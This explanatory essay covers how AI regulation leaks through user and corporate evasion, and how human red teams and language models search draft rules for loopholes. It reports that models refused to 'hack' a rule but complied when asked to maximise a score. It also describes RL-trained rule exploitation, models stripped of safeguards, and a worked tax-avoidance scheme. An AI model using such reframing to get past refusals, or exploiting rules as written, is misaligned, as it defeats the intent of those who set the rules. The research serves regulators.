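Companion chatbots are AI characters that people talk to for friendship, romance or entertainment. In *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, Nolan (2025) reported that Character.AI, one of the largest services, would end open-ended chats for users under 18 in response to lawsuits and pressure from regulators.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes how small developers pursued these users. Teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and developers advertised there. The owner of HereHaven, which opened in January 2026, openly said he was trying to profit from the exodus and that his core users were about 16 to 25 years old. Many of the new sites ask for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. One of them, Seewa AI, told users that their conversations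 were private, but its developer could read them all.

An hour on such a site may well do more harm than an hour on Character.AI, which would lower the break-even leakage rate. The evidence on how many teenagers moved is much weaker. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users, while Character.AI has millions. Another site, OpenCharacter, had 100,000 users by its developer's count, but it didn't record their ages. Some teenagers may have gone to larger uncensored services, and others may have stopped.

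Some users barred from a provider may never have left it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) cites anecdotal evidence that young people still get into Character.AI by giving a false age. A study that counted users by provider would record no movement to other providers in these cases, even though the age restriction had failed.

People who are deeply attached to an AI companion have a strong reason to evade a restriction on it, but they may not accept a different chatbot as a replacement. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes young users who supported limits on sexual content but objected to also losing emotional and creative support. A rule that removes only the sexual content would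 give them less reason to leave.

Australia's ban on social media for under-16s suggests that early measurements of compliance can be too optimistic. In surveys in March and April 2026, 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. By June, overall compliance was about 6%. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that teenagers would comply only if two in three of their peers did. Talking to a chatbot is more private than using social media, so peer pressure may matter less.

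California will soon provide a more direct test. In September, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the state would limit children's chatbot sessions. Researchers could measure the leakage by recording how long children spend on each service, including small ones, before and after the limits apply, and doing the same in a state without them.

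### Workplaces, schools and fake nude images

Employers' rules on AI resemble a regulator's, and many employees break them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. Among employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided. The survey doesn't measure a leakage rate, because many of these people would have used public tools even if their employer had no policy.

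*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and partially sighted software professionals, eight of whom worked at companies that prohibited generative AI. Some of them admitted using it secretly, and three people used personal laptops to avoid detection. These workers had an unusually strong reason to evade a ban, because AI helped them keep up with sighted colleagues.

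This kind of leakage can defeat the purpose of a ban. Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after staff uploaded secret source code to a public chatbot. An employee who responds to such a ban by pasting code into a chatbot at home creates the same risk, and the company is less likely to notice. An approved tool that keeps data inside the company would remove much of the reason to use outside chatbots.

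School restrictions have the same weakness. New York City's first block on ChatGPT, from January to May 2023, covered school networks and devices, so a pupil with a phone could still use it. The block could affect supervised classwork but could do little to prevent ChatGPT's use for homework.

Websites that make fake nude images from ordinary photographs are a different case, because the harm falls on people who never use them. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in 2024, and within about a year ten had gone offline or become unavailable in California. We can't tell from these closures how many fewer images people made, since users can switch to another site. But if the remaining sites are no worse than the closed ones, the break-even leakage rate is 100%, so the closures reduce harm unless all of the use moves elsewhere.

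Open-weight models could weaken rules on both fake images and companion chatbots. OpenCharacter let users connect models that had their safety restrictions removed. One researcher told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that some users teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards. Running a model at home takes some skill and a suitable computer, so casual users are the most likely to give up, and those who persist may be the people a rule most needs to stop.

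### Companies that relocate or withhold products

Companies can also move, but moving does little to escape a law that applies based on where users live. A company may instead change only its legal arrangements, without moving any offices. As the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one. This reduced Facebook's legal exposure for the users it moved, but the law still protected its European users.

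Companies usually relocate for several reasons. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, when American restrictions on investment and chips were making a Chinese base less attractive. Singapore also offered easier access to foreign customers, so the move is weak evidence of the effect of any one rule. Other Chinese developers have stayed in China and rented chips abroad.

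A company that *withholds* a product stays where it is and refuses to sell in the regulated market. Pornhub did this in most American states with age-verification laws. More often, AI companies have delayed products in the EU:

- Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU in July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator.
- Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from EU iPhones, citing the EU's competition rules for large technology platforms. They arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the American release.
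- Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, excluded developers based in the EU. Europeans could still use other companies' products built on the models.

Privacy and competition law contributed more to these delays than the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. Companies also have reasons to release products at home first, and to blame regulation for delays while lobbying against that regulation. An analyst could estimate a rule's effect by comparing the delay in the EU with the delay in similar foreign markets without the rule.

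When a company withholds its service from a jurisdiction, users can move to unregulated providers even if they would have accepted the rule. Adults in Texas who were willing to show identification could not do so on Pornhub, because the site had closed to everyone there. Legislators should therefore predict how companies will respond before they predict what users will do.

### When companies apply a strict rule everywhere

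Companies sometimes do the opposite and apply a strict market's rule to their customers everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the *Brussels effect*, after the EU's influence on products sold around the world. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which companies change their products abroad, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

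Bradford argues that the Brussels Effect requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and customers who can't easily move out of the regulator's reach. Making separate versions for different markets must also be costly for companies.

These conditions determine whether a company complies everywhere, complies only in the EU or withdraws. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year in the EU before paying $20 million to comply with a new rule. Maintaining a separate European version would cost $10 million, while applying the rule everywhere would cost $8 million in lost foreign revenue. The company would apply the rule everywhere, which would leave it with $22 million instead of $20 million. If a separate version cost only $2 million, the company would comply only in the EU. If it earned only $25 million in the EU and a separate version still cost $10 million, both options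 would lose money and it would withdraw.

The cost of making separate versions of an AI product for different countries varies greatly between rules. A company can switch an age check or a warning label on and off by country at little cost. A duty that changes how a model is trained is harder to confine to one market, because the company would have to train a second model. A required safety test also benefits foreign users if the company fixes the faults it finds and sells the same model everywhere.

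In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's privacy law to consumers worldwide, while Facebook moved its non-European users out of the law's reach. Both companies had to obey the law in Europe, so a large market and a strict law don't guarantee that companies will apply the same rules elsewhere (the "Brussels effect").

Several researchers doubt that the AI Act will have a large Brussels effect. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicts only a limited one. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the concept may overstate the Act's influence abroad, but says it is too soon for an empirical test. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues that the Act could even reduce the global reach of EU policy.

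A Brussels effect can make the leakage rate negative. Suppose that regulated use falls from 100 to 60, as in the first example, but unregulated use falls from 10 to 6 because some foreign providers adopt the rule. The leakage rate is then −4/40, or −10%. An analyst who assumed that use could only move towards unregulated services would miss this benefit.

### A lesson from carbon leakage

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one country limits its carbon emissions, emissions may rise elsewhere, an effect called *carbon leakage*. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed model-based estimates of the leakage rate and found that most were between 5% and 25% when countries did not tax the carbon in imports.

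Leakage can occur without any factory moving. If a large group of countries burns less coal and oil, world fuel prices fall and people elsewhere burn more. A researcher who counted only relocated factories would miss this part of the increase.

AI rules could have a similar effect through the price of computing. If a strict rule reduced chatbot use in a large market, chatbot providers would need fewer chips. Chips would then become cheaper, which would help unregulated providers win new customers. Some of those customers might never have used a regulated service, so a study that followed only people who switched would miss them.

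Comparing a regulated country with an unregulated one wouldn't solve the problem, because cheaper computing would increase unregulated use in both. The researcher would also need to estimate how much the rule reduced demand for computing, how far prices fell as a result, and how much unregulated providers expanded in response.

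## Searching draft rules for loopholes with human red teams

Drafters can look for responses like these before a rule takes effect by *red-teaming* it. People play the companies and others the rule would affect, and search the draft for ways around it. The term comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy.

### How a red team works through a draft

Published exercises follow no common method, and many stop once they have a list of loopholes. A full test would go further:

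1. The drafters write down the rule's purpose in a sentence or two, separately from its text. Without this, the team can't tell a loophole from a change the drafters would welcome.
2. The team lists everyone the rule affects and what each of them wants. The list should include customers, rivals, auditors and the officials who will enforce the rule.
3. Members play each actor and search the text in order. They look for ways to fall outside its scope, then for exemptions they could claim, then for ways into a category with lighter duties.
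4. They estimate the cost of each response, including lost sales and the risk of a penalty, and drop any that would cost more than complying.
5. They rank the rest by how likely each one is and how much it would damage the rule's purpose.
6. The drafters rewrite the text to deal with the highest-ranked responses, and check what the new wording would cost companies that had always planned to comply.
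7. A fresh team searches the new draft. The first team would tend to check the gaps it already knew about, and the new wording may have opened others.

### An invented clause on insurance claims

Suppose a legislature wants to stop insurers from turning down valid claims because of errors by AI. The first draft reads: "An insurer that uses an AI system to refuse a claim must have a qualified employee review the refusal." One insurer's AI system refuses 100,000 claims a year. A proper review takes half an hour of an employee's time at $40 an hour, so complying costs $20 a claim, or $2 million a year. The red team finds three cheaper responses (all the figures are invented):

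| Response | Cost to the insurer | Likelihood | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each refusal after 90 seconds | $0.1 million a year | High | High |
| The system refuses nothing, but keeps asking for documents until half the customers give up | $1.1 million a year | Medium | High |
| The AI system writes a fixed table of rules, and ordinary software applies it | $0.4 million once | Low | Medium |

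The first response works because the draft doesn't define a review. It is also plausible. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals that software had prepared, though Cigna disputed the report. The third response ranks lowest because the insurer would have to rebuild its software, and a court might still decide that an AI system had refused the claims.

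The drafters try again: "An insurer must not use an automated process to refuse a claim, or to leave it undecided for more than 30 days, unless a qualified employee has examined the file and recorded reasons specific to that claim." This deals with the delays and the table of rules, and makes a 90-second approval much harder to defend.

A fresh team finds a response that still works. The AI system writes the specific reasons, and the employee opens the file, skims it and signs. At three minutes a claim, this costs $200,000 a year, a tenth of the cost of a proper review. Banning software from writing the reasons would achieve little, because an inspector couldn't tell whether software had written them. The drafters could instead require independent assessors to re-decide a random sample of refused claims, with fines for insurers that made too many errors. That would measure wrong refusals,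 which are what the legislature cares about, rather than how claims are reviewed.

### Ways around the EU's AI Act

Yew and colleagues' taxonomy of avoision is a detailed example of the third step. It sorts responses into three tiers by how much of the EU's AI Act would still apply. To be included, a response must obey the letter of the Act, defeat its intent and make economic sense.

In the first tier, the company escapes the Act's *scope* and has no duties under it. This tier includes the nominal human reviewer, or "veneer", and a geographic version of it. In that version, an AI system runs outside the EU, and a person there reads its output and makes a decision that affects someone in Europe. The company then argues that Europeans received a human decision, not the output of an AI system.

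The second tier covers *exemptions*. The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and it doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could label a project as research while knowing that its data or models would probably be used in products. It could also claim the open-source exemption by releasing a model that is too expensive for almost anyone else to run.

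In the third tier, the company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a *category* with lighter duties. This tier includes training-compute gaming and shifting duties between a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, which uses it. Providers have the heavier duties, but a customer that changes a system's intended purpose can become its provider, so a developer has a reason to define that purpose narrowly and leave customers responsible for any other use. To avoid the provider's duties, a deployer can adapt a system with written instructions instead of retraining it, and argue that it hasn't modified the system enough to become the provider. If both succeed, neither accepts those duties.

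Most of these responses are hypotheses that Yew and colleagues support by analogy with other areas of law. They acknowledge that courts may find some implausible, and the Act's wording gives courts grounds to do so. Its definition of an AI system lists recommendations among the possible outputs, so a system may still be covered after a company adds an employee to approve its recommendations. To prevent circumvention, the preamble expressly extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU.

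Two of the analogies also involve arguments that failed. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to processing on remote servers, but a court refused to dismiss the case. American companies and universities have tried and failed to excuse patent infringement as experimental use. A third analogy, Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, was illegal, so it is a precedent for evasion, not avoision.

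Yew and colleagues propose repairs for each tier. Lawmakers could state that systems with human or software veneers remain covered, technical standards could define open source, and independent assessors could assess risks in place of the companies. But the taxonomy doesn't include cost estimates for each response or rank the responses by likelihood, so a regulator would have to do both before deciding which repairs to make.

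### Red-teaming the enforcers of SB 1047

Officials can misuse a rule, just as companies can. *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (Chilson 2024) tested California's bill SB 1047 mainly for abuse by officials. Neil Chilson had held a senior post at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency. The bill, a forerunner of SB 53, would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". This included certain kinds of damage costing at least $500 million and other grave harms "of comparable severity".

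In Chilson's first scenario, a security company sends out a faulty update that disables millions of computers and causes $400 million of damage. A small firm's code-checking tool, built on a large developer's AI model, had missed the fault. An ambitious prosecutor pursues the developer, which is famous and has the most money, and argues that $400 million is comparable to $500 million. The prosecutor also uses the damage itself as evidence that the developer didn't take reasonable care.

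In the second scenario, officials want to slow AI development even though nothing has gone wrong. When a developer submits its safety plan, the officials open an investigation into whether the plan is adequate, demand more information and ask a court to halt development until the investigation ends. Chilson also suggests testing the bill against a resentful employee, a company that wants to delay a rival, a criminal who blames the model for a crime, and an auditor who wants to keep a client happy.

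A judge might reject these readings of the bill, but Chilson argues that enforcers often don't need a judge to accept them, because companies settle to avoid the cost of a trial. The FTC resolves most of its consumer protection cases this way. In 2019, Facebook settled with the FTC for $5 billion over the use of personal data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

Chilson opposed SB 1047 from the start and asks readers to imagine an extremely aggressive prosecutor. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but he doesn't estimate how likely either scenario is, and almost any law looks dangerous if its critics list only the worst ways to use it. Supporters could still have used his findings, for example by replacing "comparable severity" with a fixed sum, which would have blocked the prosecutor's first argument. Legislators had already removed criminal penalties and an agency's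 power to invent new requirements, partly in response to concerns that some supporters had dismissed as fanciful. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no prosecutor tested Chilson's readings.

### Comments on a federal reporting rule

Public consultations can also expose loopholes, although respondents usually have other aims. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that developers of powerful AI models and owners of large computing clusters report to it every quarter. The reports would cover the past quarter, plans for the next six months and the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2024).

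METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, supported the rule. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) is mostly about keeping the reports secure and choosing good safety tests, but it also identifies two drafting faults. First, BIS asked developers to describe measures to "improve performance" on safety tests. If a test measures how well a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a higher score means the model is more dangerous, so METR proposed "improve safety" instead. Second, BIS named particular dangers, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves, in its explanation of the rule but not in the rule's text, so a developer could have read the text as letting developers decide which tests were relevant.

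The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) came closer to taking the role of the regulated companies. It pointed out that quarterly reports give a developer a reason to start a risky training run just after filing one. A developer that filed on 1 April and decided the next day on an unplanned ten-week run could finish in mid-June, before its next report. MIRI proposed that developers notify BIS of such decisions promptly, for example within a week. It also suspected that some customers of computing companies would keep their use just below the reporting threshold, and wanted BIS to collect information about customers in that range too. MIRI didn't estimate the burden on the many small customers who weren't trying to avoid reporting.

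President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule, so nobody found out whether developers would have responded in these ways.

### Governments that test drafts routinely

The European Commission began something similar, called "fraud-proofing", in 2001. Its *Prevention of fraud by building on operational results* (2007) describes four stages. Officials set criteria for high-risk areas of policy, identified those areas, picked out proposals that needed checking, and consulted the EU's anti-fraud office before adopting them. The procedure covered only threats to the EU's own money, such as false claims for subsidies, so it would not have applied to a law like the AI Act.

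In 2007 the Commission decided that the procedure had achieved its aims, because the main financial laws had been through it. It kept the checks available on request but switched mainly to recommendations drawn from fraud investigations. Investigations give better evidence that a weakness matters, but they reveal only weaknesses that someone has already exploited.

South Korea's anti-corruption agency has reviewed draft laws since 2006 for features that make corruption more likely, such as vague criteria that give officials too much discretion. These reviews resemble Chilson's search for abuse by enforcers more than a search for corporate loopholes.

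The Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams* proposes a permanent team of people and AI systems to review every US technology policy before the government issues it. One of its examples is China's decision to restrict exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, after the United States restricted chip exports. A team that played only chip companies would have missed that response, because it came from a government.

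### How often red teams are right

No one has measured how many of a red team's predictions about an AI rule come true. The best available evidence comes from American tax law. On 7 December 2017, less than two weeks before Congress's final votes on a large tax bill, thirteen tax experts published *The Games They Will Play* (Avi-Yonah, Batchelder and colleagues, 2017), which listed ways around the bill and proposed repairs for most of the problems. When Congress released a new version, they analysed it over a weekend and published *The Games They Will Play Update* before the vote.

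One of their predictions was largely correct. The bill limited how much state and local tax people could deduct from their income when calculating federal tax. Avi-Yonah and colleagues listed four ways for states to help residents avoid the limit, including tax credits for charitable gifts to the state and taxes on businesses in place of their owners. They weren't sure whether a state tax on business income would remain deductible, but the federal tax authority confirmed in 2020 that it would.

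*SALT Cap PTET Workaround* (Bloink and Byrnes, 2025) reports that the charitable and business-tax methods became the two main workarounds, and that only the business-tax method survived. Thirty-six states now use it, according to Walczak's *Senate Softens Blow for Pass-Throughs Using Current SALT Workarounds*. Bloomberg Government's *Quadrupling SALT Cap May Vex States With Passthrough Entity Tax* attributes much of the shortfall in the revenue expected from the limit to these state taxes.

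Another prediction was less accurate. The bill gave a tax break to owners of *pass-through businesses*, such as partnerships, whose profits count as their owners' personal income. Avi-Yonah and colleagues warned that employees would become owners or contractors to qualify. A law firm's junior lawyers, for example, could form their own partnership and sell their services to the firm. *How Do Business Owners Respond to a Tax Cut* (Goodman, Lim and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that the tax break had turned employees into contractors. It did find that partnerships had cut by about 10–15% the kinds of pay to owners that didn't qualify for the break.

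The missing contractors don't necessarily mean that the warning was wrong. *The Games They Will Play* (Kamin, Gamage and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the report, notes that the Treasury proposed regulations in August 2018 to stop some of the games. One proposed rule presumed that a former employee who went on doing the same work for the same firm was still an employee. If a warning leads officials to close a loophole, nobody uses it, and the warning is counted as a miss in a simple count of correct predictions. The count also leaves out loopholes that the team never noticed.

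A better test would have the team record the probability of each response, both to the draft as written and after any repair. A few years later, researchers could check the second set of probabilities against what happened and look for responses the team had missed.

### Who should be on the team

Twelve of the thirteen tax experts were law professors, and the other was a practising lawyer. Four people did most of the drafting. Shaviro (2017), in *Newly published report on taxpayer game-playing under the Republicans' tax cut act*, says the report also drew on many analysts who didn't sign it. A team testing an AI rule would need some different skills. Engineers can say whether a redesign is feasible and what it would cost, and former enforcement officials know which breaches an agency would notice. Someone from a small company that intends to comply can point out duties that are harder to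 meet than they look.

The regulated companies' own lawyers know the most about likely responses, but they may keep the best loopholes to themselves or exaggerate problems to weaken the bill. Former employees and lawyers who have advised several companies have less at stake. The team should also include both supporters and opponents of the rule, because a team of opponents may be more interested in listing alarming problems than in finding workable fixes. Many of the tax experts disliked the whole tax bill, as Chilson disliked SB 1047.

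### Whether to publish the findings

A published list of loopholes also shows people how to use them. The accounting blog Going Concern joked in 2017 that many people were reading the tax report for "planning ideas". The risk depends mostly on who would otherwise have missed the loopholes. Avi-Yonah and colleagues wrote that tax lawyers were already preparing to exploit the bill, and large AI companies can afford equally good advice. Publication helps smaller companies more, because they couldn't have paid for the search themselves.

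If the red team publishes a loophole before a vote, legislators can fix the text and would be embarrassed not to. Once the rule is in force, a fix may take years, while companies can exploit a published loophole at once. The team could then do what computer security researchers do, which is to report a flaw privately to the software maker and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. A legislature would need much longer than that to fix a loophole, but a regulator that can issue guidance might not.

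### Gaps that cost more to close than they save

In *Red Teaming the Law*, Yew and Demirchyan model drafting as a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. This model works for finding loopholes but not for deciding which to close, because closing one can burden honest companies without benefiting anyone.

The redrafted insurance clause is too broad. The drafters replaced "AI system" with "automated process" to stop insurers from using a table of rules written by AI. But suppose the insurer also uses ordinary software to refuse 300,000 claims a year from people whose policies have expired or who have filed the same claim twice. Under the new wording, an employee must examine each of these claims. At three minutes a claim, this would cost $600,000 a year and protect almost nobody.

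The table of rules was the least likely of the three responses. If the insurer had a 10% chance of using it, and it would wrongly cost customers $3 million a year, the expected harm is $300,000 a year. Closing the gap this way costs twice as much as it saves. Unless legislators give customers' losses more than twice the weight of insurers' costs, they should return to the term "AI system" and have the regulator watch for such tables.

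They could instead keep "automated process" and exempt expired policies and duplicate claims, which would be cheaper for honest insurers. The next team would then search the exemption for loopholes, perhaps by asking what else an insurer could call a duplicate. *Can we rely on law*, a forum essay on AI and legal loopholes, describes this as a general drawback of trying to anticipate every workaround. Drafting takes longer, the law becomes more complex and more expensive to follow, and companies have a reason to look for new ways around the amendments.

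## Searching rules for loopholes with AI models

A human red team takes up experts' time, and each redraft of a rule ideally needs a fresh team. Within minutes, a language model can write dozens of plans for getting around a rule. Experiments since 2025 show that models can find real loopholes this way, but people still have to work out which plans would succeed.

### Rewarding a model for exploiting simulated rules

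Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 of these on real regulations with loopholes that officials later closed, such as American rules on drug patents, insider share sales and bankruptcy. They removed the amendments that closed the loopholes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 are invented and contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 have the same planted loopholes but are set in fantasy worlds.

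In each case, a language model reads the rule and a scoring scheme, and writes a plan to score as many points as it can. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. In the airline case, for example, it plays a traveller who earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 for arriving. A round works like this:

1. The model writes six plans.
2. A second AI model, the simulator, translates each plan into actions from a list the first model can't see, works out the consequences and calculates a score.
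3. Plans that break a rule earn nothing. The others earn more if they score higher, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that it writes more plans like the ones that earned most.
5. An AI model writes a new rule, or patch, to close each loophole that worked, and the patch applies from the next round.

The main experiment ran for ten rounds, giving 60 plans per case. The model in training was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model from 2025.

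In one of its airline plans, the traveller would buy a cheap ticket to a more distant city and get off at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage because checked bags go on to the final stop. The traveller would also avoid linking a frequent flyer account to such bookings, which is a way to avoid getting caught and so is closer to evasion than to avoidance. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key.

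### How much the search found

*Recall* is the share of the answer key that a search finds. If officials later closed ten loopholes and the model's plans used six of them, recall is 60%. *Precision* is the share of the plans that match a loophole in the key. If 36 of 40 plans match, precision is 90%. A search with high recall and low precision finds most of the loopholes but also produces many useless plans.

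Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with three searches that wrote the same number of plans without any training. These are the results for the 32 real regulations:

| Search method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Writing all the plans at once, with no patches | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Combining and altering the best earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
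| Asking again after each round of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |

The untrained model found nearly as many amendments as the trained one when it wrote all its plans at once. Assuming ten amendments per case, as in the airline case, it found 172 of 320, and the trained model found 196 (61%). Training made the results worse in the fantasy worlds, where the trained model found 52% of the planted loopholes and the untrained one found 61%. A regulator that can't afford to train a model could therefore get most of the benefit by asking an existing model for many plans. It should ask for the plan with the best outcome, because models often refused when bluntly asked to "hack" a rule but almost never refused to maximise a score.

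High precision also has a drawback. A plan that matches nothing in the key may be useless, or it may use a loophole that nobody has noticed, which is what a regulator most wants to find. After Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates, about 13% of the trained model's plans for the real regulations matched no amendment. An AI model rated the plans' feasibility, so the study doesn't establish how many of the unmatched plans would work in practice.

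### What patching achieved

Liu and colleagues extended five of the cases to 100 rounds, and the model kept finding loopholes throughout. In the drug-patent case it found 64, and the AI that wrote the patches added 58 rules. Later plans often used the same trick as earlier ones but followed the wording of the patches more carefully. Many patches addressed the visible signs of a loophole but not its mechanism. For example, a ban on paying a rival cash to delay a cheaper drug would still let a company offer a valuable licence instead.

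The patches made the rules harder to exploit. In four of the five cases, the scores peaked early and then fell. In the last round, no plans passed in four cases and 17% passed in the fifth, though a single round is a small sample. So the search never stabilized, but its gains shrank. The experiment also left out what the extra rules would cost honest companies.

Liu and colleagues tested heavier penalties by multiplying the points lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. The AI model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes. This agrees with the compute-threshold model, in which higher fines don't deter a developer that avoids the rule lawfully.

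### Whether the model was remembering

The model's training data may have included accounts of the real amendments. In the drug-patent case, its patches appeared in roughly the order of the actual reforms. The first limited automatic delays in approving cheaper copies of a drug, as Congress did in 2003. The next ones restricted payments to rivals for delaying their copies, which the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues present this as the model repeating the history of reform and then going beyond it, but the training data of a 2025 model could have included those bills too.

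The fantasy cases are the best evidence that the model isn't relying on memory alone, since it can't have read about those worlds. But an AI model wrote the loopholes in them from a list of ten common types, so they may be easier to find than a flaw that experienced drafters have missed.

AI also did most of the judging. To check it, two people independently decided whether 100 plans used the loophole that a given amendment had closed. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. The AI judge's decisions matched the final answers on 93. In a separate check, people accepted about 90% of the simulator's translations of plans into actions. The matching was therefore fairly reliable, but neither check shows that the simulated consequences resemble real ones.

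None of the regulations Liu and colleagues name is an AI law. Loopholes in an AI law may be harder to find, because they can depend on engineering as well as wording. For example, using distillation to stay below a compute threshold works only if the smaller model is good enough to sell. A better test would use rules that officials amended after the training data of the model being tested ended. The chip export controls would suit such a test well, because the government has amended them several times and Nvidia's responses are public.

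### Planted flaws in legislation

An earlier experiment produced a much lower figure. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) studied unnoticed flaws in the law that cause serious disruption as soon as someone discovers them. The term comes from computer security, where a zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about. Their main example is the clause in Australia's constitution that bars dual citizens from parliament. In 2017 several politicians turned out to be dual citizens, the deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

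For the test, lawyers planted flaws in real legislation, spending three to ten hours on each. In one law, they narrowed some definitions so that it no longer covered conduct people would expect to be illegal, though the changes looked harmless. Each model received the original and altered versions and had to identify the serious flaw and explain why it mattered.

The best of the six models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, and the worst, OpenAI's o4-mini, less than 2%. The margin of error on the top score was 13.5 percentage points, so the ranking means little. The models could compare the two versions, so spotting the altered words should have been easy. The harder part was probably tracing a changed definition to the duties that depended on it.

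This 10% isn't comparable with SocioHack's 61%, for several reasons:

- **Number of attempts.** Sadler and Sherburn scored each attempt separately, while Liu and colleagues counted a loophole as found if any plan in a case used it. With an independent 10% chance each time, 60 attempts would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.
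- **Accepted answers.** Each altered law had one correct answer. A SocioHack plan could match any of several amendments, and a broad plan could match nine at once.
- **Publicity.** The SocioHack loopholes in real regulations were already public, whereas the lawyers had invented theirs for the test.
- **Feedback.** The SocioHack model learned from the score of each plan. Sadler and Sherburn's models had only the text.

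Better models don't explain the gap, since Qwen3-30B is generally weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Sadler and Sherburn's scores are also out of date, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with models from 2026. Progress on other legal tests suggests that a rerun would give higher scores. By May 2026, for example, the testing company Vals AI had retired *CaseLaw*, its set of questions about Canadian court cases, because models' performance had levelled off near the top. But answering questions about a case is easier than finding a hidden flaw in a statute, so we can't predict the new scores from this.

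### Searches of tax law

Tax research gives better evidence on whether AI-written plans would work, because an expert has graded some of them. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known strategies for reducing American taxes. For each one, they gave two models from 2024 the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a strategy. The expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

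One of the successful strategies appears to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and tax authority documents and found no earlier example. The strategy uses an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. In an invented example, a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund and each bet moves by $1 million. The fund first closes the losing bet, and the taxpayer reports a $900,000 loss. Other investors then put in money until the taxpayer's share is only 10%. Later in the same year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer reports a $100,000 gain. The taxpayer now has a net loss of $800,000 to set against other income, although the bets cancelled out.

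Models were much worse at rejecting bad strategies. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that the strategy would fail. Three newer models still judged between 12 and 20 of the broken versions "viable", meaning a taxpayer would have a reasonable basis for trying them. AI grades for complete strategies also agreed poorly with the expert's. Claude Sonnet 4 graded half of them higher than the expert did.

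This makes checking the main expense. At o1-preview's success rate, an expert would have to read about three strategies to find one that works. Many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, so assuming each check takes three hours, finding a working strategy would cost about $10,000. A tax authority could easily justify that for a loophole worth millions. But people had already narrowed the search by choosing the legal texts, and searching the whole tax code would probably produce more failures.

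In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) turned parts of the law into a computer program, which made plans easier to check. They simulated an American company that owns a technology patent and sells in four countries. The program could create foreign subsidiaries, move the patent between them and have one subsidiary rent it to another. It tried thousands of combinations and calculated the tax on each.

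The researchers then compared structures that did business in all four countries. Although these had the same sales, their after-tax profits fell into distinct groups, and the most profitable group relied heavily on two provisions of Dutch law. A second program searched for features that the low-tax structures shared. It found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that rented the patent to a Dutch company, which rented it on to the others. This arrangement was the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which multinational companies used to avoid billions of dollars in tax between about 2000 and 2020.

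The program had rediscovered a famous scheme from rules that people had selected and written in code. Fratrič and colleagues wanted language models to do the coding, but even the larger ones made too many mistakes. Such a system can therefore search only as much law as people can code, and it can't find a loophole in a provision nobody has included.

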